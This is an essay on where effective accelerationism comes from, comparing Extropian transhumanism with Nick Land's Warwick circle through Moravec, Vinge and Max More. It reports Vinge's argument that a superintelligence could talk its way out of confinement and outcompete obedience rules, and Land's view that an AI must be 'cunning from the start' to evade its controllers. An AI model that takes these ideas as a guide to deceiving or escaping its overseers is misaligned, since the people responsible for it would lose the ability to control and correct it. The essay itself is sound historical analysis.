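# Where effective accelerationism comes from: Nick Land's accelerationism or Extropian transhumanism

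## What are the three movements, and what would count as descent?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter and the newsletter site Substack in 2022. Its supporters want artificial intelligence, markets and energy use to grow as fast as possible, and they oppose most attempts to slow AI down for the sake of safety. Writers usually trace its origins to one of two groups from the 1990s. The Extropians, most of them Americans, were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They hoped to live for centuries or forever. The other group gathered around the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick in England. Land saw capitalism and technology as a single self-reinforcing process, and he welcomed the prospect that it would outgrow human beings and human control, which he expected to happen.

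The choice of ancestor affects how one reads e/acc's slogans. An Extropian who calls for acceleration is promising people now alive longer lives and better bodies. For Land, acceleration will happen to people whether they like it or not, and they may not survive it.

### The Extropians

In January 1988 Tom Bell, a graduate student in Los Angeles, was reading about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and wanted a word for movement the other way, towards more information. He chose "extropy". "Negentropy" already existed, but it had a narrow technical definition, as he later explained under his list name in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (T0Morrow, 1997). Bell signed himself Tom Morrow. His friend Max O'Connor became Max More, taking the name as a constant reminder to keep improving, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. More had grown up in Bristol and studied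 at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the body after death in the hope of later revival.

The two friends launched *Extropy* magazine in the late summer of 1988. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew several of the group, puts the first print run at 50 copies. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, says the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997. An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. Sources disagree on when the Extropy Institute, the non-profit behind these projects, was founded. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gives 1992, but the letter that closed the institute gives 1990.

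The Extropian movement was never large. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's 1995 profile for the London *Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people following the mailing list, and an institute that was an office upstairs in More's apartment. The members were programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They talked about privatising the oceans and the air, and about uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer so that the person continues there. More's 1997 statement of the group's principles includes "Boundless Improvement", "Self-Ownership" and "Spontaneous Order", which is the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises from people's separate choices without a planner. Goertzel reports that the doctrine expressly ruled out socialist Extropians, and suggests "libertarian transhumanism" as a near-synonym for the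 outlook.

The circle was small, but many of its members later became well known. The economist Robin Hanson wrote for the magazine, as did Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, who both became famous in cryptocurrency. Goertzel's essay also describes a young Extropian named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wanted to build a machine smarter than people as soon as possible. Yudkowsky later became the best-known voice warning that such a machine could kill everyone, and so one of e/acc's main opponents. Even if e/acc descends from the Extropians, so do the people it was founded to oppose.

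The institute's board closed it in May 2006. In the announcement, *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006), its president, Natasha Vita-More, called the mission "essentially completed". A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, also mentions that the institute had little financial support. Vita-More put her hopes for the future in More's Proactionary Principle, which counters the precautionary principle by holding that society should consider what it loses by blocking a technology as well as the risk of allowing it.

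### Land and the Warwick circle

Land began teaching philosophy at Warwick in 1987. His closest ally was Sadie Plant, a lecturer at Birmingham who wrote about technology and feminism, and in 1992 they presented an essay called "Cyberpositive". The title reversed an idea of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener prized negative feedback, in which a system corrects its own drift, as a thermostat does. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction, so the system runs out of control. The music journalist Simon Reynolds explains in *Renegade Academia* (2009), which he reported in 1999 and later put online, that Plant and Land favoured positive feedback, particularly the tendency of markets to break down structures of control. They built on a passage by the French philosophers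 Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had asked whether the revolutionary course might be to go further with the movement of the market instead of withdrawing from it.

Graduate students at Warwick gave these ideas an audience through their Virtual Futures conferences. The first, on 6–8 May 1994, drew some 300 people and was partly funded by its own techno night; the Virtual Futures organisers recall having almost no budget. According to *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994*, Land gave the closing plenary, titled "Meltdown". In his essay of the same name, he described man as something for the process to overcome, "a problem, drag". The second conference, in May 1995, was much bigger, but attendance figures differ. In *Cyber seers*, a report for *The Times Higher Education Supplement* the following month, Durham (1995) counted 540 people. Writing for Virtual Futures twelve years later,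 Dan O'Hara, one of the organisers, remembered just under a thousand at the Saturday evening session.

Plant moved to Warwick that autumn as a research fellow and brought a group of her Birmingham students with her. With Land, they formed the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, which dates itself from October 1995. Warwick had expected something like internet studies, but the unit produced "theory-fiction", prose that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk novels, complexity theory, jungle music and, before long, numerology. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork to make the unit an official centre. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, could therefore tell Reynolds that the CCRU had never officially existed, though he conceded that an office fifty metres down the corridor had its name on the door.

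Land ran the CCRU for its last year on campus. The department did not count the group's work as philosophy, and he gave up his post in 1998. The CCRU carried on for a while in rooms above a branch of The Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa. Land had a breakdown in the early 2000s after a period of heavy amphetamine use, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Land*, and dropped out of public view before moving to Shanghai. For about a decade almost nobody outside the art world read him. That changed after Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who had both known him at Warwick, collected his essays in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). The first edition ran to a thousand copies.

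In 2012 Land published a series of online essays called "The Dark Enlightenment", which took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction, the movement that formed around the two men, rejects democracy and equality and would prefer states run more like companies, under a chief executive. Land connected this to his older work by arguing that democratic and egalitarian policies only hold acceleration back. Not everyone who knew him accepts the connection. Brassier complained in 2017 that a man who used to say politics was dead had turned to standard reactionary stuff. Anyone who traces e/acc to Land therefore has to say whether they mean his thinking in 1994, when he wanted markets to dissolve every political order, or in 2012, when he was recommending one.

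### A critic's word

Land did not call any of this accelerationism in the 1990s. Benjamin Noys, a British literary theorist, gave the word its present sense and meant it as a criticism. He used it on his blog in 2008 and in print in 2010, in his book *The Persistence of the Negative*. According to a *Guardian* history quoted in afterxnature's *Iain Grant, Ray Brassier, and Robin Mackay reflect on accelerationism* (2017), he borrowed the word from a science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, though whether he did so knowingly is disputed.

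Marx held that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys used "accelerationism" to mean the reply that one should crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself, so that the worse things get, the better. He attributed this view to a handful of French books of the 1970s, by Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. Land had pushed the idea furthest.

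Within a few years, some of the people Noys was criticising had adopted the label and then fallen out over it. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for a left accelerationism. In *Escape Velocities*, an essay from the same summer, Williams (2013) explains that they broke with Land because he had confused speed with acceleration. Williams argues that capitalism moves fast, but only within limits that never change, and that by itself it had lately delivered little beyond slightly better consumer gadgets. He concludes that the left should take over the existing systems of finance, logistics and production and put them to post-capitalist use. Right accelerationism became the name for Land's own position, which combined unrestrained capitalism with neoreactionary politics to keep democracy from interfering. Around 2016 and 2017, a third set of bloggers and Twitter users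 advocated "unconditional" accelerationism. They thought both camps were deluded because nobody can steer the process.

Online, these became l/acc, r/acc and u/acc. Far-right terrorists also use the word "accelerationism" for violence meant to bring on social collapse, but that usage has little to do with Warwick and even less with e/acc.

### E/acc

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced a further variant, effective accelerationism (e/acc). The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records the tweet, which presented e/acc as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and the responses to it. Many people asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Jezos later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke.

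The name makes fun of two things. "Effective" comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, and that has put a lot of money and talent into the risks of AI. The "/acc" comes from the labels that accelerationists had been giving one another for the previous five years. So the founders had at least seen the labels of Land's readers and opponents. But they could have made the joke without reading Land's *Fanged Noumena*, so the name doesn't show how much of the philosophy they adopted.

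Bayeslord, another pseudonymous account, co-founded the movement with Jezos and often spoke for it. A third writer, Swarthy, published an early statement of the idea on Substack. For a year and a half the public knew them only by these names. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, and Verdon confirmed it. He is a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded a computer-hardware company called Extropic.

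By that time e/acc had spread beyond a small group on Twitter. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and in March 2023 an open letter with more than a thousand signatures had asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Technologists who disliked the letter now had a movement to join. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among its prominent supporters. Supporters called their opponents "decels", for decelerationists. The New Atlantis cites an informal poll in which e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right.

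### Three grades of evidence

The first e/acc tweet came sixteen years after the Extropy Institute ended and twenty-four years after Land resigned. No organisation spans either gap. If e/acc inherited anything, it did so through texts its founders read or people they knew, and the evidence for that falls into three levels of strength.

The strongest form of descent is documented influence, where someone demonstrably used a source. The second issue of *Extropy* carried a review of *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec about machines that succeed humanity. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists the reviewer as Max T. O'Connor, who later became Max More, so we know More had read Moravec. A review, quotation or footnote shows that a writer read a source, but not whether the writer agreed with it. People sometimes cite books for decoration, so the later text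 should also use the borrowed idea in its argument.

Declared ancestry, in which a movement or someone writing about it claims a forebear afterwards, is weaker. When Mackay and Armen Avanessian edited an anthology of accelerationism in 2014, they put Karl Marx and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler at the front. ArtReview's *#Accelerate* (2014) describes the result as "a sort of historical backstory". The editors' choice is evidence of how accelerationists in 2014 wished to see themselves. In *Nowhere Fast* (2023), the blogger Xenogothic, who wrote a good deal on accelerationism from the inside, complains that histories of the subject are full of "slippery retcons", meaning changes that later episodes of a story make to earlier ones.

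Claims about a movement's ancestry call for caution, because both its members and its critics have reasons to make them. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, writes that e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction. Noys knows the field and may well be right, but he makes the remark in passing and cites no e/acc text that borrows from either. Denials of ancestry call for the same caution. Ccru's *Communique One* (1998), a message the unit sent to Reynolds, announced that the CCRU "has no genealogy", but Reynolds names sources for the unit's writing, among them Deleuze and Guattari and the cyberpunk novelist William Gibson.

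A founder's statement carries more weight when he says which essay he read, when he read it, and what idea he took from it. Such a statement is testimony, and readers can check it against what he wrote at the time.

The last kind of evidence is resemblance, where two groups have similar ideas but no known route connects them. It is the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to overrate, because two groups can resemble each other by drawing on the same source. The 1990s groups are an example. More told McClellan that new research on complex systems supported his economics, since it showed the value of a system "without people in the middle" setting prices. At Warwick, Plant and the CCRU were enthusiastic about street markets and other trade that organises itself from below, and they also drew on chaos and complexity theory. Both groups were reading about complexity, as were many people in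 the early 1990s, so the likeness doesn't show that one copied the other. The Californians combined it with Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and the Warwick group combined it with Deleuze and Guattari.

Editors of ancient texts look for shared mistakes to work out whether one manuscript was copied from another. Two manuscripts can agree on a correct reading because both go back to the same sound original, but if they share a peculiar mistake, it is much more likely that one was copied from the other or that both were copied from a third that already had it. With ideas, the counterpart of the mistake is an odd word or an unusual step in an argument. A founder of e/acc could have picked up a liking for free markets from Hayek, the Extropians or a few years in San Francisco, so it is poor evidence of descent from any one of them. "Technocapital", Land's word for technology and capital as a single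 process, is better evidence because a writer is much less likely to arrive at it by accident, although a writer can pick it up from someone else's tweet without reading Land.

Even a meeting in person would not by itself show descent. Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born computer scientist and committed Extropian, attended Virtual Futures on Land's campus over a weekend in May 1995. Durham described him as one of the conference's techno-optimists and also quoted Land on the graduate students' hard work. Chislenko could have carried ideas in either direction between Land and the Extropians, but Durham does not say that the two men spoke.

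## What did both 1990s groups take from Moravec and Vinge?

Whether or not Land and Chislenko spoke that weekend, their circles already shared a source, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast when computers would match the human brain, described a way to move a person's mind into a computer, and predicted that machines would take over from humanity. The Extropians drew mostly on the mind transfer, while Land drew mostly on the takeover. There is good evidence that the Extropians also used a 1993 paper on the singularity by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The paper looks like a source for Land's circle too, but there is no good evidence that they used it.

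### Moravec's estimate

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, begins with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which scientists understood better than any other large part of the nervous system. Light falls on about 100 million receptors, other cells pick out spots, lines and movement, and a million output fibres each send a result to the brain about ten times a second. Computer vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs for the same jobs, and their programs needed at least 100 instructions for each result. Matching the retina's ten million results a second would therefore take about a billion instructions a second, roughly the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

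Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain took more guesswork. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second, a million times the power of a typical desktop computer. He had also plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since the beginning of the century, and found that the cost fell a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate it would fall a millionfold in forty years, so a personal computer should match the brain around 2030. A supercomputer would do it in a little over twenty years.

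The compromise matters less than one might expect, because when costs fall that fast, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that Moravec scaled by volume when he redid the calculation for a later book, which on the 1989 figures would raise the estimate of the brain's power tenfold. The date depends much more on whether the cost trend continues and the software keeps up. Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order that animals had, and to be ready by about 2030 for the reasoning programs that other AI researchers were writing.

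### Two futures in one book

Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to machines far smarter than him explain their discoveries in baby talk, and he proposed mind transfer as a way to avoid it. In the procedure he imagined, a robot surgeon opens an awake patient's skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The surgeon maps the top few millimetres, records the signals passing between the neurons and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient then tests the program by holding down a button, which makes electrodes feed the program's output to the rest of the brain in place of the layer's own. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the unneeded tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on a computer. The surgeon withdraws the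 hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

Because the surgeon works slowly and the conscious patient checks each layer, it is hard to say when the patient would have died. If the surgeon instead scanned the brain all at once and then destroyed it, a sceptic could say that the patient had died and a copy had woken up.

Moravec did not expect the uploaded person to stay intact for long, however. He thought an uploaded mind could run a thousand times faster, keep back-up copies of itself, and exchange memories with other minds until most of what it remembered had happened to somebody else. Life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning". He expected this to end in a civilisation that spread outward from the sun, turning lifeless matter into mind.

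Moravec is blunter elsewhere in the book. *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, on organism.earth, includes a passage about a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned that people depend on two stores of information, their genes and the culture they keep in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could continue without the genes. Moravec called this a genetic takeover, and he thought one had happened before. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things to reproduce on Earth were clay crystals, and that carbon molecules at first depended on the crystals and later replaced them. Moravec expected machines to replace DNA in the same way. Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, an interview with Moravec, that Moravec was not worried because he thought the robots would love us.

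### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Moravec's hardware forecast and asked what would follow. He wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways this could happen. Somebody might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" along with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He needed Moravec's forecast because all but the biological route depended largely on better hardware.

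Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, with each step taking less time. The mathematician I. J. Good had made this argument in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests each change in the world, but people can imagine the outcome first, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could simulate outcomes much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals. Vinge called the change a singularity because every model people had for predicting the future would stop working at that point.

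Good had added that the machine would need to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not believe anyone could lock it up, since a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules of obedience, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour versions without them. He thought economic, military and artistic competition would also prevent governments from stopping the development, even if all of them feared it. He listed human extinction as one possible result and suggested that there might be worse ones, judging by how people treat animals.

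Vinge was not certain that any of this would happen. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in chips might stall before closing the gap. He had also hoped that "intelligence amplification", his term for improving people with computers and networks, would be a safer path, but by the end of the paper he said only that it might give people more options. He thought that even in the best future, a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow so much that it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

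### What *Extropy* printed

More's review of *Mind Children* was an early sign of the magazine's interest in Moravec, who became a contributor. Reboil credits him with two articles in the magazine's seventeen issues. One of them, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), does not fit the picture of Extropians as people who cared only about their own long lives. Moravec begins by conceding outer space to robots, because he thinks biological humans are badly equipped for it. He writes that organisations of increasingly intelligent machines will expand, transform whatever they occupy, and compete by finding ever more refined uses for the matter they already have.

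Moravec published the essay in *Extropy* in March 1993, but it began as a talk at a library-technology conference in Chicago, according to Elon University. A reader who had asked Moravec for the text posted it to alt.cyberpunk, an internet discussion group, so his ideas also reached cyberpunk readers independently of the Extropians.

Contributors to the magazine treated uploading as an engineering problem. Stafforini's summary of an *Extropy* collection gives an estimate of 10^16 operations a second and 10^18 bits of memory to simulate a brain accurately. That speed is about a thousand times Moravec's figure, or twenty more years on his cost curve.

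Robin Hanson wanted to know how uploads would live. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) put him first among *Extropy*'s thinkers, and said that reading his theories of uploading made the ground shift beneath you. *Pattern Identity*, a later essay, quotes his 1994 article in the magazine. His uploads have tiny bodies that glow like Tinkerbell, and they might live underwater to keep cool. Billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building. Those who felt alienated could have miniature trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day, so an upload's day would last about five and a half ordinary minutes.

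That much detail is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that our models fail at the singularity. In 1998, Hanson, More, Chislenko and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed to a critical discussion of Vinge's concept. More argued that even a superintelligence would have to work with people, companies and other machines, and that their slowness would limit how fast it could change the world. Vinge's influence on the Extropians is well documented, but More, at least, did not accept the sudden break that had made Vinge's paper so alarming.

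### Moravec at Warwick

In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land quoted the passage from *Mind Children* about carbon molecules taking over from the clay. He had just discussed Freud's account of trauma, in which something from outside breaks through an organism's defences, and he applied that account to the history of life. On this view, the rise of DNA was "a planetary trauma", and another was coming. A few pages later, he identified the new invader as the "planetary technocapital singularity", which he said was guiding living things towards "post-carbon replicator usurpation".

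This influence is well documented, because Land cites Moravec's book and builds his own argument on a step he took from it. He also changed that step a good deal. In Moravec's account, engineers build the robots that succeed humanity. In Land's essay, it is capital that replicates, spreading through people as a virus spreads through its hosts and changing what they want. Artificial intelligence doesn't begin as a laboratory project in his essay either. Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future", meaning that the end point already guides the steps leading to it.

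"Machinic Desire" does not describe a patient undergoing Moravec's surgery. The surgery does come up in a horror story in "Occultures", a set of texts from a 1999 collaboration between the CCRU and the artists' collective Orphan Drift. Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky are characters in the story, and they worry about an invented colleague, Oskar Sarkon, whom a computer interface seems to be eating. The CCRU clearly knew about the procedure, because the narrator jokes that Moravec was not usually squeamish, having already suggested burning out the brain in layers.

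The sources that set the Warwick group apart help explain why it took so little interest in Moravec's surgeon. Land took from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* the view that desire does not belong to individuals but is a process of production that runs through bodies, machines and markets, with each person as one of its parts. Moravec's elaborate procedure is meant to preserve one such part. Land's only academic book, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), was about the French writer Georges Bataille, who held that life receives more energy from the sun than it can use and must sooner or later squander the surplus. A reader of Bataille could see waste and loss as the purpose of life, whereas the Extropians had named themselves after the opposite of entropy.

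William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) supplied the picture of a machine that has to escape. Its artificial intelligence, Wintermute, schemes to evade a police force that keeps such machines in check. In "Meltdown", Land borrows these "Turing cops" and concludes that a real AI would have "to be cunning from the start". The index of Land's *Fanged Noumena* has seven entries for Wintermute and two for Moravec.

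### A different singularity

Vinge has no entry in the index. "Meltdown" opens with Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", but Land is unlikely to have borrowed the idea from Vinge's paper. He had already used the phrase in "Machinic Desire", which appeared in the same year as the paper and may well have been written first. He could have met the idea in Vinge's earlier work, which included a 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, but nothing in the index suggests that he did.

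Vinge and Land also meant different things by "singularity." Vinge's lies in the future and starts when somebody creates a mind greater than a human's. Land's started in the Renaissance, when rational methods and ocean navigation combined with the growth of commerce, and has been speeding up ever since. "Meltdown" dates its thresholds to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, with the gap between them halving each time from 256 years to one.

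Gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total, here 512 years, so an infinite number of thresholds would fit in before 2012. Mackay and Brassier, introducing the essays, say Land's global circuit "reaches infinite density" in that year. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Moravec's curve has no such point, since something that grows a thousandfold every twenty years is still finite on any date. Vinge's ever-shorter generations of machines come closer to one, but he gives no formula for them. Land gives no measurements for his thresholds, which follow from the arithmetic alone.

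Shared reading would explain much of the likeness. Vinge's references include Moravec, Cairns-Smith, Minsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and the biologist Lynn Margulis, and all five are in Land's index. Vinge and Land also both doubted that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could keep a machine obedient. Vinge called the idea a wonderful dream of "a willing slave", and Land wrote of an AI chained up in "Asimov-ROM". But anyone who read science fiction could have thought of Asimov, so the evidence supports only a resemblance between Vinge and the Warwick group.

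The index has no entry for More, Hanson or Chislenko either, and Chislenko's weekend at Virtual Futures is still the closest thing to contact between the groups. The index to one man's essays can't rule out other contact, because the CCRU wrote a good deal that is not in the book, and the speaker lists of the Virtual Futures conferences might still show that an Extropian spoke there. But neither group needed the other to find Moravec, since a university press had published him and both groups quoted or reviewed him directly.

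### What a shared source does to the search

Because both groups drew on Moravec and Vinge, e/acc's ancestry is harder to trace. Moravec had said by 1989 that intelligence should spread from Earth and turn dead matter into mind. An e/acc writer who says the same could have found the idea through the Extropians, who published Moravec, or Land, who quoted him. The writer could also have found it in Moravec's own book, or in a later populariser such as Ray Kurzweil, whom Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists among its heroes. Likewise, a writer who thinks competition makes superhuman AI unstoppable may have read Vinge directly. Finding either idea in e/acc therefore doesn't show whether the movement descends from Land or the Extropians.

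Changes to the source are more useful for tracing influence. A writer who treats capital as becoming intelligent, or who dates the take-off from the Renaissance, is following Land's alteration of Moravec, even if only at second hand. The Extropians altered Moravec much less, so a debt to *Extropy* would be much harder to spot. Someone who looks forward to waking up in a new robot body could have taken the idea straight from *Mind Children*.

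## Should people survive the change, or only intelligence?

Moravec's uploaded patients and his robot heirs would be hard to tell apart from the outside, since both are machines that think faster than people and have no human body. The Extropians and Land disagreed about whether it matters which of them takes over. A few centuries from now, every person might have gradually become a machine mind, or people might have died out and been replaced by machines with no connection to any of them. No biological humans would be left in either case. An Extropian would say that everyone survived in the first case and no one did in the second, but Land would see no difference that matters.

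### The person who benefits

More's first definition of transhumanism does not settle the question. In "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy" (1990), he described a class of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, guided by values that promote life. Intelligent life would evolve beyond its human form whether people survived the change or only intelligence did. More was still quoting this definition years later in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*.

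*The Extropian Principles*, which More revised many times, are clearer about who is supposed to benefit. The January 1996 version puts "an unlimited lifespan" among the first things for Extropians to seek (More, 1996). More wanted them to examine any plausible way of conquering death, including research on ageing, biostasis (suspending the body, as in cryonics) in the meantime, and possibly uploading in the long run. He defined posthumans as "potentially immortal" persons and expected people who had already become transhuman to turn themselves into posthumans, so the same people would survive the change.

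More told the *Ottawa Citizen* in 1995 that Extropians cared about the environment because they planned to live a long time and to come back to Earth after going into space. "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about," he said. "It's ourselves."

Later versions were more cautious about technology, but it was still meant to benefit people. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), More changed the "unlimited" lifespan to an "indefinite" one, and by 2003, in the text that the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, it was "open-ended". He dropped biostasis and uploading from the section on self-transformation, explaining that he had deliberately left out particular technologies. In 1996 he had looked forward to "merging with our intelligent technology", but now he wrote of integrating it "into ourselves". He added that Extropians do not pursue technology for its own sake,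 and that tools should suit people instead of making people conform to them. In a mailing-list post headed *v2.5 vs v3.0*, one reader complained about losing "Boundless Expansion" after years of chanting it.

### Becoming someone else without dying

Anyone who promises people that they will survive such changes needs an account of what survival is. More gave one in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, which he later put on his blog (More 2014). It builds on *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that a person's existence over time consists in psychological links, with no soul or other deep fact behind them. He distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what one did, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding an old belief. Continuity is an overlapping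 chain of such links. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at five, but she is still continuous with that child if she had many direct links from each year to the next.

More accepted this framework and held that a person could continue even if an abnormal and unreliable process carried the links, so a mind moved to a computer could still be the same person. He rejected definitions of death based on the heart or on consciousness, and proposed one based on information. On that definition, a frozen patient is not necessarily dead if the brain still holds the information that made up the person.

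In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), More then asked which links matter most. He ranked memory near the bottom. If he woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories but was timid, indecisive and bored by politics, he argued, he would still be himself with Churchill's memories added, not Churchill. He ranked values near the top because they influence which desires people act on, which skills they learn and what they plan to do with their lives.

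A link also needs the right sort of cause. In one of More's examples, Sarah intends to read the complete works of Aristotle but gives up. The next year Brian, who has never heard of her, reads them all. He has done what she intended, but nothing of Sarah lives on in him, because her intention did not cause his reading.

More differs from Parfit mainly over how fast a person can change and still survive. Parfit's rule was that a person continues as long as at least half of the usual links hold from one day to the next. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014) tests this rule on somebody who has 40 per cent of their characteristics replaced every day. The person passes because 60 per cent carries over each day, but after four days only about an eighth of the original characteristics remain. More doubted that anyone could live through that intact. He proposed instead that a person continues as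 long as the changes come slowly enough for that person to assimilate them, which means fitting each new belief, desire or ability in with the rest. If the changes come faster, he thought, the earlier person disintegrates and a different one takes their place.

More argued in 1995 that someone who became drastically stronger, cleverer and kinder all at once might cease to exist, just as they might after a massive stroke. This fits badly with the mood of the Principles. In 1996 he boasted that Extropians "change too rapidly to feel future shock".

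### Why Land thought humanity overrated itself

In *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land sets philosophers the rule of avoiding "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism", by which he meant describing reality as if it had to fit human minds and needs. Vincent Lê, a philosopher in Melbourne who wrote the first book-length study of Land, treats the rule as the key to everything Land wrote afterwards. Lê reconstructs the argument behind it in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science* (2018).

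Land's main target was Immanuel Kant, who held that people can know things only as they appear to minds like ours, never as they are in themselves. Land objected that this made the human mind the measure of everything, since it ruled out in advance anything that did not fit. It is hard to see how anyone could think about what lies beyond thought, but Land started from death. He argued that when a thinker dies, the thinking stops and the world carries on, so reality must be more than what people make of it. He therefore used mortality as a test, and held that philosophers who could not face the end of their own thinking were still flattering their readers.

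In the early 1990s, Land came to see capitalism as a process that had the same effect as death and was already under way. It was dissolving the customs and institutions that people had built around themselves, and it was on course to produce machines that could out-think them. In "Circuitries" (1992), he allowed that this might take a few decades, but he called it superstitious to expect human dominion to last for centuries. *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026), a report on the launch of Lê's book, quotes his comparison of human brains to medieval villages, "cramped and parochial places to be". Land reasoned that if thinking goes better without people, it never belonged to them, and that machine intelligence would demonstrate in practice what he had been arguing against Kant.

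In *The no-human future*, Lê (2026) uses this motive to explain why Land's politics changed. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolution against capitalism would end humanity's privileged status. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it more thoroughly.

Ray Brassier, who co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, thinks Land broke his own rule against putting people at the centre. According to Lê, Brassier objects that Land identifies reality itself with capitalism, which is a human way of organising society. Brassier appeals instead to the eventual death of the solar system, which does not depend on human beings.

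Land's argument also doesn't show that survival does not matter. Even if human survival makes no difference to the universe, it doesn't follow that people should not care about it. A patient can know that her death would make no difference to the galaxy and still have every reason to take her medicine. Max More also believed that no higher power looks after humanity, and he concluded that people should look after themselves. He based the importance of survival on what each person values, and Land's criticism of Kant does not apply to that position.

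### "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future"

This is the best-known sentence in "Meltdown", and it comes right after the list of dates that ends with 2011. Read as a forecast for those years, it was wrong. In 2011 Land postponed the prediction in a blog post called "2035, Probably Earlier".

Land's sentence rules out anything human surviving the change, but it leaves open whether some of what survives used to be human. The obvious reading is that everybody dies, and *Meltdown* does describe a body count rising through a series of world wars and, later, molecular machines melting the Earth to pulp. But many of the people in the essay change without dying. Industry pushes workers towards "cyborg hybridization", and the skins of young people turn "mottled and reptilian" as they attach themselves to machines. Land also remarks that "intelligent infections tend their hosts", which would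 be pointless if the hosts were about to be killed.

Land was also concerned with more than the species. He used the phrase "Human Security System" for everything that keeps people in control, from world powers down to the smallest unit that governs anything. He counted the self, like the family and the nation, as a false unity that people defend against change. Near the end, he borrowed the language of video games to ask, "Can what is playing you make it to level 2?" The reader is only the character in the game, and Land was asking whether the player will reach the next level.

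More could sound very similar. The introduction to his *From Human to Posthuman* gives his view that humanity's time is almost up. But he meant that people would transcend their humanity, and he explicitly rejected the idea that they would destroy themselves.

### Did Land want it to happen?

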